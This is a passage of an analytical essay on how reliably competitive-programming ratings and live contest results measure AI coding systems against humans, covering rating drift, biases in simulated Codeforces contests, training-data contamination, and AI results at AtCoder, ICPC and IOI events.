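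Codeforces recalculates ratings when it removes cheaters, which can lower a user's rating even if their place improves. In November 2024, Codeforces displayed a notice that it had temporarily rolled back the rating changes of the latest rounds. After one recalculation, a user moved up from place 271 to place 264, but their rating dropped from 1,673 to 1,666. The user suspected that many more accounts had been removed from the lower ranks, and the arithmetic supports this. An opponent rated 1,400 has a 17% chance of finishing ahead of someone rated 1,673, so removing one such opponent improves that person's expected place by 0.17. Removing about 41 of them improves the expected place by seven, which matches the improvement in actual place, and removing more lowers the rating that the same performance earns.

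There are few measurements of generative AI's overall effect on ratings. In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC*, its explanation of the late-2024 rules, AtCoder said the impact was "not significant at present" but gave no figures. That was before the Codeforces complaints of 2025. For *FAIR*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 people from the sport and surveyed 207 contestants. They recommend checking online results against onsite contests, where organisers search the entrants and cut off the internet. If many people's online ratings rose while their onsite placings stayed the same, that would show how far cheating had distorted online ratings.

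### Unchanged programs as a yardstick

Drift is hard to measure because people's skill changes along with the scale. A computer program can stay the same for years, so if its rating falls against a changing population, its opponents at each rating have become stronger, which is deflation.

Users of the chess site Lichess have tried this. The site hosts three Maia bots, which imitate human players of different strengths. Judging by eye from the rating graphs, the user manmanmanmanmanman noticed that all three had lost more than 100 points in three years, and called them a "standard candle", the astronomers' term for an object of known brightness. Others replied that ratings on the site can move by 200 points within months, and that the bots may mostly meet the same regular opponents, who learn how to beat them. In that case, the decline would be weak evidence of drift across Lichess. If Codeforces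 ratings had deflated at the same pace, about 33 points a year, drift would explain only about 45 of the 193 points between the leaders of December 2024 and April 2026.

Zheng and colleagues rated three fixed models on successive Codeforces contests up to spring 2025, though not as a test of drift. All three ratings dropped sharply in the most recent contests. At high effort, o4-mini fell from a peak above 2,300 to around 1,900, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points in a few rounds and ended near 1,400. Deflation can't account for most of this, because it would have lowered all three ratings by similar amounts. Human ratings also had no comparable drop, and the mean of the top ten was only 62 points lower in February 2025 than in September 2024.

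Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters may have started to exploit the models' weaknesses to frustrate cheaters. Um_nik, who coordinated a Codeforces round, wrote that the site's rules do not ask setters to make problems resistant to language models, though individual setters could still do so. Cheating could also lower the models' ratings in another way. If low-rated accounts solve a hard problem with AI, its difficulty rating drops, and a model then gets less credit for solving it. Chance probably also played a part, especially in the peaks.

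Models may also have seen old problems in training. Pan and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 did significantly worse on Codeforces problems released after 2022, possibly because it had memorised earlier ones. Someone who ran GPT-4 on contests from 2020 to 2024 would see its rating fall and could mistake the drop for deflation.

To test for drift properly, testers would save a model with published weights, along with its settings, tools and number of attempts. They would run it only on contests held after its training ended, in the same divisions every year, and compute its rating with the same formula. They would repeat each run to average out the model's randomness. Testing several models of different kinds would help separate drift from changes in problem style, since drift should lower all their ratings about equally, while problems aimed at one model's weakness should not.

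The test's main drawback is the time it takes. A 95% interval of ±100 points on the difference between two periods requires about 40 contests in each period if the model's per-contest spread is 223 points. If the spread is 500 points, it requires about 200 contests in each, which would take almost four years per period at one round a week.

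## How simulated contests differ from the ones humans are rated on

Even if the rating scale never drifted, an AI system's rating could be wrong because the system competed under different rules. People earn their Codeforces ratings in live rounds. In a simulated contest, the system's developers decide how many programs it may submit, how much time to count against it and which rounds to include.

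These decisions can cause bias, an error that points the same way in every contest. Random error, such as luck with the topics, raises the rating in one contest and lowers it in the next, so it shrinks as contests accumulate. With a bias of b points, a per-contest spread of s and n independent contests, the typical error of an average rating is

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose a simulation's rules raise the result of every contest by 150 points, and results have a standard deviation of 500 points. The typical error of the average result is about 218 points after ten contests, 166 after 50 and 151 after 1,000. By then the 95% interval is only ±32 points, but its centre is still 150 points too high.

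### Four sets of rules

The table compares the rules behind four sets of published ratings. DeepSeek describes the protocol for its V4 model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Simulation | Past contests | Submissions per problem | Failed attempts that count | Time charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeElo | 54, without Division 1 | up to 8 | those before the first success | none |
| Nvidia's models | 40 or 51 | 8 | average over all possible orders | none |
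| OpenAI's o3 | 12, Division 1 or combined | up to 10, picked from 1,162 | those before the first success | median human score |
| DeepSeek V4 | 14, Division 1 | 10, drawn at random from 32 | average over all draws and orders | median human score |

A human in a live Codeforces round can resubmit without limit, but loses 50 points for each failed attempt before a successful one, and more points for every minute that passes. During the round, the site tells contestants only whether a program passed the "pretests", a first batch of tests. It runs the rest afterward. OpenAI let o3 submit against the full tests, so the model learned of failures that a human would have discovered only after the round. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* argues that this matters little, because Division 1 pretests usually catch what the full tests catch.

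### How many attempts, and in what order

Quan and colleagues stopped at eight attempts per problem to avoid flooding Codeforces with submissions, and they acknowledge that the limit may lower their ratings slightly. It barely affected OpenAI's o1-mini, which solved 26.9% of the problems with one attempt, 39.7% with four and 40.0% with eight. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, was still improving, from 29.4% with four attempts to 32.9% with eight.

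The submission limit mattered far more for the version of o1 that OpenAI tuned for the 2024 informatics olympiad. Under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points. With 10,000 submissions it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

The order of the attempts matters too, because failures are penalized only if they come before a success. Suppose a model writes nine programs for a problem and one of them is correct. The model loses nothing if it submits the correct program first and 400 points if it submits it last, with an average loss of 200 over all orders. With three programs, one of them correct, the most it can lose is 100 points.

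Zheng, Dong and colleagues measured this effect in *When Elo Lies*. They started with 79 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025 and kept the 37 for which they could check every problem, a total of 260 problems. The official tests are secret, so they had a language model write difficult inputs and ran the official solutions on them to get the correct outputs. Together with Codeforces's sample tests, this gave 13,691 tests. For problems with many valid answers, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program to check them.

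The researchers then gave eight of the contests, two from each division, to five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each model wrote three, six or nine programs per problem, and they rated each model twice, once with its correct programs first and once with all its failures first.

The largest gap between the two ratings was 394 points, for Qwen3 in the Division 2 contest of Round 1028. The largest gaps for o4-mini, MiniMax-M2 and DeepSeek V3.1 were 320, 284 and 236 points. Typical gaps were much smaller. For example, DeepSeek V3.1's average gap rose from 17 points to 70 as the number of programs increased.

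A developer who always submits the correct program first biases the rating upwards, while submitting programs in a single random order adds only random error. Averaging over all orders, as DeepSeek and Nvidia do, removes both errors for a system that can't tell which of its programs is best. The order hardly mattered for o3, because its first submission passed on about 60 of the problems it solved.

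### The speed effect

In an ordinary Codeforces round, the points for solving a problem fall steadily from the full score at the start to about 52% of it in the last minute. A system that answers at once keeps almost all the points, so it can finish ahead of people who solved harder problems or solved the same ones more slowly.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a rating of 2,727 for o3 without explaining its method in detail. A Codeforces user, raoxj (2024), then calculated in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* what a very fast system would have to solve to earn such a rating. The calculation covers eight recent contests open to Division 1 and assumes that the system solves problems in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest, within the first minute and on the first attempt.

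In the Division 1 contest of Round 990, for example, the contestant with the performance rating closest to 2,727 scored 2,492 points. raoxj's figures imply that the first two problems were worth 1,250 points together and the third 1,500. To match that score, a system that solved the first two instantly would need to solve the third, which has a difficulty rating of only 2,100, about 83% of the time. With one failed attempt on every problem, it would need to solve the third about 93% of the time. In the three rounds that were purely Division 1, the hardest problem a system needed to solve was rated between 2,100 and 2,400. raoxj called this extremely impressive, but quite different from having a chance at problems rated 2,700.

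A small example shows the same effect. Four people enter a two-hour round with problems A to D, worth 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 points and rated 1,400, 1,800, 2,200 and 2,600 in difficulty. Each problem loses 0.4% of its value per minute. The table gives the minute at which each person solved each problem.

| Contestant | Rating | A | B | C | D | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 2,600 | 5 | 20 | 55 | 115 | 3,660 |
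| Ivan | 2,400 | 6 | 25 | 70 | – | 2,468 |
| Jo | 2,200 | 10 | 40 | 110 | – | 2,160 |
| Kim | 2,000 | 12 | 60 | – | – | 1,236 |

An AI system now enters the contest, solves A, B and C, and fails D. If the simulation deducts no points for time, the system scores 3,000 points and finishes second, with a performance rating of about 2,558. The hardest problem it solved is rated 2,200. If the simulation instead gives the system the median score of the people who solved each problem, it gets 484 + 870 + 1,080 = 2,434 points and finishes third, with a performance rating of 2,300. The assumption about time alone changes the rating by 258 points, within the 200 to 300 that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues estimated for LiveCodeBench Pro. The problem-difficulty method, which ignores time, gives a rating of 2,415.

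So raoxj's reasoning holds in the example, but speed also raises human ratings. Ivan and Jo solved the same three problems, and Ivan finished ahead only because he was faster. A rating that rewards real speed correctly predicts who will finish ahead in a contest. It is misleading if readers take it as a measure of how difficult a problem the system can solve, or if the simulation assumes the system is faster than it is.

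Most of the argument does not apply to o3, according to details that OpenAI published in 2025. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts, rather than assuming an instant answer. DeepSeek later adopted this rule for V4. OpenAI's researchers also say that scoring o3 by its real thinking time, on a large enough cluster, would have produced a higher rating.

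The problem-by-problem results show that o3 could solve problems of the difficulty its rating implies. It solved nine of the twelve problems rated between 2,600 and 2,800, when a contestant rated 2,724 would be expected to solve about six. It also solved one rated 3,300 and one rated 3,400. Applying the problem-difficulty method without a prior to all 102 problems gives a rating of about 2,800, with a 95% interval of roughly ±140. o3 failed the two problems whose official ratings of 1,900 and 2,000 are probably far too low, and correcting those ratings would raise the estimate further. The published 2,724 therefore doesn't depend on a speed advantage, although it does depend on ten attempts per problem.

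On very hard problems, the median rule credits the system with the pace of the strongest and fastest contestants, because they are mostly the ones who solve them. The median can also come from very few matching humans. For example, o3 solved one problem after eight failures, and few people would have kept going that long.

Li and colleagues handled the uncertainty more openly in 2022. They reported AlphaCode's percentile in each contest with a simulated time penalty, with no penalty, and with the maximum penalty, so readers can see how much the assumption matters.

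### Candidates, effort and tools

The ten submissions per problem were chosen differently for o3 and DeepSeek V4. For o3, OpenAI sampled 1,162 answers to each problem and used a learned scoring function to pick the best ten. By OpenAI's figures, ten answers drawn at random would have solved about 62 of the 102 problems, and ranking added about ten more. DeepSeek drew its ten at random from 32, so V4's result doesn't reflect any ability to recognise its best answers.

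*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek's earlier tests on the informatics olympiad and the university programming finals. In those tests, DeepSeek filtered out programs that failed the sample tests or were too long, and used a model to remove answers containing an admission of failure.

The amount of computation per answer has a similar effect. V4's larger version was rated 2,919 at high reasoning effort and 3,206 at maximum effort, under the same rules in the same contests. The smaller version rose from 2,816 to 3,052. By Elo's formula, the larger version at maximum effort would finish ahead of the same model at high effort about 84% of the time.

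A large computing budget biases a simulated contest if the system could not have finished its work before the contest closed. The budget alone is not a bias, because a developer could bring the same one to a live contest. OpenAI's researchers note that o3's real submission times would depend on how many processors were available. Of the simulations discussed so far, the one by Li, Tian and colleagues is the strictest about time because it enforced the official limit.

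Differences in tools can favor either the model or the human contestants. Humans compile and test their programs before submitting, so a model that can't run code works under harder conditions. o3 could run code, and for some problems it wrote a slow but reliable solution and compared its answers with those of its fast one, as careful human contestants also do.

The programming language also affects a model's rating. When Quan and colleagues let models choose, nearly all of them used Python more than 95% of the time. Every model they tested in both languages got a higher rating in C++, which runs faster and so exceeds the time limits less often. Of the 250 human submissions they sampled, 201 were in C++. A simulation that makes a model write Python therefore tends to underestimate the model.

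Weak tests push ratings up. Quan and colleagues report that about 4% of programs that pass every test in CodeContests, an older public dataset, still give wrong answers, and about 42% are too slow. The team avoided this problem by submitting to Codeforces itself. DeepSeek used tests its own experts wrote, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues warn that their generated tests may accept some wrong programs.

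### Which contests count

In their second experiment, Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared ratings across divisions, using three programs per problem with the failed ones first. DeepSeek V3.1 was rated 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, a difference of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 ranged from 2,389 in Division 1 to 1,501 in Division 4, and MiniMax-M2 from 2,054 to 1,501.

Much of this comes from the ceiling in the lower divisions. In Wang and colleagues' tables, first place in a Division 4 round is worth only 1,503 to 1,522 points, so Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 probably won or nearly won theirs. The ceiling explains about 570 points of DeepSeek's 1,122-point gap, the drop from 2,070 to 1,500. The rest comes from a poor result in the easiest division. Because of the ceiling, including lower divisions biases a strong system's rating downwards.

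The Division 1 figures are even less stable, because they come from only two contests. MiniMax-M2's two ratings have a mean of 2,054 and a standard deviation of 1,352, which implies about 3,010 in one contest and 1,098 in the other. DeepSeek V3.1 also got 1,098 in one of them, so this is probably the rating for solving no problems. The full benchmark has only three Division 1 contests among its 37 (the division counts in the paper add up to 35). These results show that the choice of contests matters, but they don't reliably measure how much it matters for the strongest systems.

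The choice of contests may also explain DeepSeek-R1's two ratings, 2,029 and later 1,530. The 1,530 rating is labeled "Codeforces-Div1" on the model card that Nvidia hosts. This suggests that DeepSeek had changed the set of contests, but doesn't prove that the change explains the whole difference. The choice of contests could plausibly make a difference that large. In LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues used the same method to rate R1 at 1,522 on Division 3 problems and 1,055 on problems from combined rounds.

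The same model card gives 1,930 for R1's successor, R1-0528, which is 400 points higher than R1 when both are measured the same way. Comparing 1,930 with R1's original rating of 2,029 would wrongly suggest that the update made the model about 100 points worse.

Excluding contests or problems that are hard to grade can also bias ratings. OpenAI excluded one contest because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues discarded 111 problems whose answers they could not verify. Models often do worst on interactive problems and those with many valid answers, so such exclusions probably raise their ratings.

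### Differences between runs

Across the repeated runs described earlier, MiniMax-M2's average over the same eight contests differed by up to 349 points, and DeepSeek V3.1's three averages ranged from 1,365 to 1,580.

With only eight contests, a single problem can cause much of such a difference. The Division 1 problem that DeepSeek V3.1 solved in only one of two runs was worth 1,348 points in that contest, which moves the average over eight contests by about 168.

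This kind of error is random, but repeating the runs reduces only the part that comes from the model's own randomness. If every run uses the same eight contests, the luck in the choice of contests stays in the average. For example, suppose the model's randomness contributes 300 points of spread per contest and the choice of contests contributes 400. One run over eight contests then has a standard error of 177 points, and ten runs over the same eight reduce it to about 145. One run over 80 different contests takes the same amount of computation as those ten runs and has a standard error of 56.

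### Problems seen in training

The official solutions and thousands of accepted programs appear online after each round. A model trained on them can reproduce an answer it could not have worked out itself, which no live contestant can do.

Suppose a system rated 3,000 attempts 50 problems with a difficulty of 3,000 and is expected to solve 25. If it remembers the answers to five of the 25 it would otherwise miss, it solves 30, and the problem-difficulty method rates it at about 3,070. Adding a thousand problems with the same share of remembered answers would narrow the interval around that rating but would not remove the 70 extra points.

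The main protection against testing a model on problems it has already seen is to use only contests held after its training data end. OpenAI did this for o3 and also searched for similar text to confirm that the problems were new to the model. DeepSeek's protocol for V4 gives the contest dates, May to November 2025, but no end date for the training data. Solvita's contests, as noted earlier, probably took place before the models' training data ended.

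Contamination is not inevitable. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from informatics olympiads held between 2023 and 2025 and found minimal evidence of memorisation. It compared results across release dates, tested how familiar the models were with the tasks, and measured how closely their code resembled existing code. This finding applies only to that benchmark, so other sets of problems need their own checks.

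### What simulation offers developers

Developers have good reasons to simulate contests. Codeforces restricts AI in live rounds, and even with permission, a model entering one round a week would take about a year to complete 50. By then, the developer would probably have replaced it. Simulating the same 50 rounds takes only computing time, and the developer can repeat the simulation to measure how much the model's results vary.

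Simulation also allows several models to attempt the same problems under the same rules, so much of the bias affects all of them and partly cancels out when they are compared. DeepSeek's protocol is therefore better evidence for ranking V4's larger version above its smaller one than for placing V4 23rd among people.

Developers can also test their rating method on people whose ratings they know. OpenAI's researchers report that their method recovered known human ratings from contest results, and that predicting a rating from a person's share of solved problems gave similar values. This checks the conversion from places to ratings, but it can't reveal a bias that affects only AI systems, such as too generous an assumption about time.

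### What a comparable rating must state

A reader can compare a simulated rating with a human's only if the developer publishes enough to judge the direction and size of each bias:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort, its tools and the programming language;
- how many programs it wrote per problem, how it chose among them and how many it submitted;
- the order in which failed attempts count and the penalty for each;
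- the time charged for each solution, with the rating recalculated for no time penalty and for the system's measured time;
- every contest used, with its date and division, and every contest left out, with the reason;
- the date when the training data end and the method used to look for leaked problems;
- whether Codeforces or the developer judged the programs, and with which tests;
- the rating formula, including what it assigns to first and last place;
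- the number of repeated runs, the result for every problem and contest, and a 95% interval.

The results for each problem are the most useful of these, because they let outsiders replace a doubtful assumption and recalculate the rating. Recalculating o3's rating of 2,724 this way shows that it doesn't depend on the model's speed. Nobody outside Google can make the same check on its 3,455, because the company didn't publish a formula or a table of solved problems with it.

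## Live contests against the best humans

In a live contest, an AI system works on new problems at the same time as the humans, so the result avoids several of the biases that affect simulated ratings. But live contests are rare, and each one gives a single result. The table lists six in which AI systems competed against strong human fields between summer 2025 and August 2026.

| Contest | Humans | Format | AI system | Result |
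|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic | 12 finalists | one task, 10 hours | OpenAI internal model | second |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 140 student teams of three | 12 problems, 5 hours | GPT-5 and an experimental OpenAI model | 12 solved, best team 11 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 804 online entrants | one task, 4 hours | Sakana AI's ALE-Agent | first by 0.08% |
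| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, heuristic | 12 finalists | one task, two days | OpenAI system | first by a wide margin |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, algorithm | 12 finalists | five problems, 7 hours | OpenAI system | 8,300 points, best human 4,300 |
| International Olympiad in Informatics 2026 | nearly 400 school pupils | six problems, two 5-hour days | Nvidia system | 535.4 points, best human 498.27 |

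### A second place in Tokyo

Three of the six contests were heuristic. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built from past AtCoder heuristic contests, describes their tasks as hard optimisation problems, such as routing and scheduling, with no known optimum. Contestants therefore keep improving their programs until time runs out.

OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour 2025 final, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak ("Psyho"), a former OpenAI employee, overtook it and won narrowly. The Decoder reports that the model ran without human help throughout, under the same conditions as the finalists. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division.

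If the model had been exactly as strong as each of the 12 finalists, it would have had a 2 in 13 chance (15%) of finishing in the top two. Its second place is therefore consistent with the model being about as strong as a typical finalist or better than nearly all of them, but it was probably not much weaker than they were.

Reports disagree about how specialised the model was. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) calls it specially adapted, while The Decoder says OpenAI has stressed that it did not train its systems for particular competitions. Understanding AI describes an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning. If heise is right, the result is weaker evidence about OpenAI's general models of that time.

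### Twelve problems out of twelve

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each team of three university students shares one computer for five hours. A team solves a problem only if its program passes all the hidden tests, and teams rank by the number of problems solved. Total time breaks ties, with 20 minutes added for every rejected program on a problem that the team later solves.

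The 2025 ICPC World Finals in Baku had 140 teams (Arizona State University, 2025). St. Petersburg State University won by solving 11 of the 12 problems. The standings reproduced in pykello's *49th ICPC World Finals Results* show that the team made no attempt at the remaining problem and had one solution accepted in the 298th of 300 minutes.

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, which would have earned first place. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest after nine submissions. If the ninth was the accepted one, the eight failures would have added 160 penalty minutes. Penalty time only separates teams that solve the same number of problems, so it could not have affected first place unless a human team also solved all 12.

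With 12 problems in the set, the largest possible lead over a team that solved 11 was one. A system able to solve 20 such problems would have had the same lead, so the margin doesn't show whether the gap in ability was small or large. The winning human team was still getting solutions accepted in the last minutes, so it might have solved the twelfth problem with more time.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the same problems, according to Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human*, so it would have finished behind St. Petersburg. Quoting only the other AI system's result, which beat every human team, overstates what AI systems of that time could reliably do, just as quoting the best of several test runs overstates a model's rating.

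The human field also excluded many strong competitors. ICPC admits one team per university and bars anyone who has already competed in two World Finals. Contestants are usually 18 to 23, according to Yao. The result supports the claim that OpenAI's system outperformed the best student team that day. It is not a direct comparison with any individual, because the three members of a team divide the work and share one keyboard.

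The 2026 World Finals have no result yet. ICPC's page for the finals now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027 in Dubai, though an older ICPC page still lists dates in November 2026.

### ALE-Agent's win and its record

The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI built ALE-Agent for heuristic contests. On 14 December 2025, the system won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. The task was to plan production in a factory where some machines make other machines. According to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), the agent submitted its first program after two hours and immediately took the lead. It then competed closely with yosupo, one of the strongest entrants, and secured first place with an hour and a half left.

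The problem setters had expected standard methods, such as always taking the best immediate step. ALE-Agent found a different one, which values machines that are not yet running as if they already were. This makes the win more interesting than routine use of a known technique, but the margin was tiny. Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* lists 848,373,282 points for the agent and 847,674,723 for the best human, a difference of about 699,000. The best human led the second-best by 736,000, so ALE-Agent's lead was an ordinary gap between neighbours in the standings, and one more improvement by the best human could have reversed the order.

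Sakana AI concluded that AI agents can now match or exceed top human experts in complex tasks that need extended reasoning, but its agent's other results are less impressive. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. CNews says it placed between 8th and 53rd in contests before its win, and that its estimated rating corresponded to 66th place among active users.

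These facts are compatible. A system with a 5% chance of winning each contest has a 40% chance of winning at least one of ten (1 − 0.95^10), and the win is the result that people hear about. A single first place is therefore strong evidence only that the system would win at least about one contest in 20, and someone ranked far below first could have a better chance than that.

The 66th place may understate the agent's strength. According to CNews, ratings in these contests do not fall after a bad result, which favours people who have entered many. The record also covers different versions of the agent. In the December contest it used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, neither of which existed in May, so a weaker version earned some of the lower places. A fair estimate of the December agent's strength would require more contests with that version.

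### How often an equal competitor wins

OpenAI won both divisions in Tokyo in 2026. A system exactly as strong as each of 12 finalists, with independent luck on the day, would have a 1 in 13 chance (7.7%) of winning a division. The two divisions had separate tasks and took place on different days, so it is reasonable to treat the luck in one as mostly independent of the luck in the other. If it was fully independent, such a system would win both 1 time in 169 (0.6%). This counts heavily against the idea that OpenAI's system was only as strong as the other finalists.

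The same arithmetic would be misleading for ALE-Agent because most of its 804 human opponents had no realistic chance of winning. It would treat them all as equally strong, giving ALE-Agent a 1 in 805 (0.12%) chance of winning and making its single narrow win look more impressive than OpenAI's two.

For a claim about the best human, the system should be assumed equal to the strongest opponent, not to the average one. Elo's formula extends to many contestants if one assumes a particular distribution for their luck. A system rated R then finishes first with probability

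10^(R/400) / (10^(R/400) + the sum, over all human entrants j, of 10^(rj/400))

With one opponent, this is the usual Elo formula. The middle row of the next table applies it to the ten people on the main Codeforces leaderboard from spring 2026, with the system's rating set equal to that of the leader, Benq.

| Assumption about the system | One win | Two independent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to each of 12 equally strong finalists | 7.7% | 0.6% |
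| Equal to the leader of the Codeforces top ten | 24% | 5.8% |
| Equal to one champion who is far ahead of everyone else | 50% | 25% |

The answer depends on how far ahead the best human is. Two wins are strong evidence that a system is better than the typical finalist, but a system level with a dominant champion would win both contests a quarter of the time. It is uncertain where a real field lies between these rows, because luck inflates the leader's published rating.

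The margin of a win is more informative than first place alone, because a system that only equals its strongest opponent will often win narrowly but rarely by a lot. The meaning of a point changes from task to task, so a lead in points is hard to interpret by itself. Comparing the system's lead with the gaps between the top humans shows how large it is, as it did for ALE-Agent.

### Tokyo in 2026

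AtCoder invited 12 competitors to its algorithm finals, choosing those who earned the most points from top-30 finishes in its hardest contest series during 2025. Unlike the student contests, these finals are open to professionals and past champions, but they leave out strong programmers who did not take part in the series that year.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists the five problems as worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five for the maximum score of 8,300. The runner-up, listed as tour1st, scored 4,300. No human solved problem C or E, so tour1st must have solved the other three, A, B and D, to reach that score.

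OpenAI's system could have failed any one problem and still won, but if it had failed both D and E, which nearly happened, it would have had 3,300 points and lost. The system solved A, B and C in under an hour, but two hours into the contest several attempts at D and E had failed. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that these two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He had still expected the system to solve every problem.

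The human contestants were far behind after two hours, and none had solved more than one problem. Typing speed explains little of the gap because, as Psyho noted, AtCoder's onsite algorithm problems require a lot of thought but are relatively easy to code.

The AI system's solutions to two problems that no human solved are a different kind of evidence from its lead in points. If 13 contestants are equally strong and exactly one solves a problem, the chance that it is the AI system is 1 in 13 (7.7%). For two such problems, the chance is 1 in 169 (0.6%) if the successes are independent. But a contestant who is having a good day is more likely to solve both, so the true figure for equal competitors lies between 0.6% and 7.7%. The two solutions therefore make the result stronger evidence than a first place decided by a few minutes of penalty time, which the AI system would get 7.7% of the time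 if all 13 were equally strong.

A problem that all 12 finalists failed is not necessarily beyond human ability. If each finalist had an independent 22% chance of solving it, all 12 would still fail about 5% of the time. People also have to choose where to spend their time. The runner-up solved D but not C, which was worth 1,000 points less. A finalist who had spent most of the seven hours on C might have solved it. A system that can run many attempts in parallel doesn't have to make this choice.

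The heuristic final, held just before, had one task that ran over two days. Contestants could resubmit without penalty after a five-minute wait, except between 22:00 and 08:00, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. Understanding AI reports that the organisers chose a problem meant to favour humans, but that OpenAI's system still won easily. Psyho said it had "completely demolished human competitors".

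Psyho guessed that humans would need at least a few more days of work to reach the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. Time is a sensible measure of a margin when points have no fixed meaning. If his guess is roughly right, the lead was much larger than ALE-Agent's. However, this is one expert's estimate, made shortly after the contest.

The two wins are the best live evidence so far that an AI system can outperform the strongest humans in contests. They support the claim for the kinds of problems AtCoder sets, in contests lasting seven hours to two days. The perfect algorithm score sets only a lower limit on the system's strength.

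### The olympiad for school pupils

The 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) took place in Tashkent in August. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports nearly 400 contestants from more than 90 countries and regions. Xu Qiwen, a student at Nanjing Foreign Language School, won with 498.27 points out of 600, after a first day he described as "not ideal".

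Nvidia's system scored 535.4 during the contest. According to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), the team followed the same time limits and internet ban as the human contestants, and submitted at most 50 programs per problem, no more than one a minute. As far as they know, no AI system had previously outscored the best human on any IOI problem set. In 2025, an OpenAI system ranked sixth, behind five of 330 humans.

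The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, so its compliance with the rules depends on the developers' account. A developer could also have chosen not to report a poor unofficial result. In Tokyo, the match between humans and AI was an announced part of the contest, so a poor result would have been public.

In each round, the system writes up to 200 programs for each problem, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses their partial scores to guide the next round. In the fifth and last round of the live run, it wrote up to 1,000 programs for each problem and ranked them on tests it had generated.

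The lead of 37.1 points is about 6% of the maximum. To help judge it, Ficek and colleagues' paper reports five runs of a standard version of the procedure on the same problems, done after the contest. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run scored below Xu's 498.27. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 22, and roughly one run in seven would score below Xu.

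Like repeated simulations of the same contests, these reruns don't account for luck in the choice of problems. They also don't account for luck in Xu's score. That score was the highest of nearly 400, so despite his first day, it probably included some good luck and was harder to beat than a score at his average level would have been.

The main limitation is that the result only supports a comparison with the best school pupils. Yao gives the typical age of IOI contestants as 17 to 19, and the contest excludes the adults who lead the Codeforces and AtCoder rankings. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) later reported full marks on the same problems for Kimi K3, an open model, in a workflow that repeatedly reviews and revises its solutions. That test took place after the event, so it has the weaknesses of a simulated contest.

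### Computing power

Human contestants in these events have one computer each, or one per team. The rules set no comparable limit on the AI systems, whose developers vary widely in how much they have published about the computing power they used.

Nvidia's team used up to 760 GB300 graphics processors over the ten-hour contest, or at most 7,600 processor-hours. Four rounds of 200 programs and one of 1,000 gave 1,800 candidates per problem, or 10,800 for all six. The team describes its result as a comparison of systems under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. Sakana AI reported spending much less, about $1,300, on ALE-Agent's calls to other companies' models.

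OpenAI has not published comparable figures. Minaiev said that the 2026 algorithm system combined a model similar to GPT-5.6 with a small program that increases the computing power used during the contest. The system had no internet access. Romero notes that, for the ICPC, GPT-5 produced an unknown number of solutions and the experimental model chose which to submit. Under the published conditions, the tests, limits and hardware specifications were supposed to be the same as for the humans. These conditions appear to cover the machines that ran the submitted programs, not the computers the models used to write them.

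In a live contest, the time limit can force a developer to use a weaker version of its system. Nvidia's team stored its model's numbers at lower precision, which made the model 3.7 times faster. Its average score for a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8% of the maximum, but the team accepted this because the extra speed let them generate more candidate solutions. When a developer does not disclose its computing power, outsiders can't tell how much a win cost or whether anyone else could repeat it.

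### A different system at each event

The contests also tested different systems, so their results can't be combined into one AI competitor's record. OpenAI's entry in the 2025 heuristic final, its ICPC pair, ALE-Agent, the 2026 Tokyo entries and Nvidia's system differ in their models, and at least some differ in how they choose what to submit. Minaiev said that six months before the 2026 final, OpenAI's system could not have solved most of the algorithm problems. A result from one year is therefore weak evidence about the system the same developer enters the next year.

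Nvidia's results also depended heavily on the contest. Before building the olympiad version, Ficek and colleagues tested a general version of the same large model on the 12 ICPC problems from 2025. It solved an average of 9.6 over five runs, fewer than the 11 solved by St. Petersburg's students. A closely related system later outscored every contestant at the IOI.

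## How much evidence a superhuman claim needs

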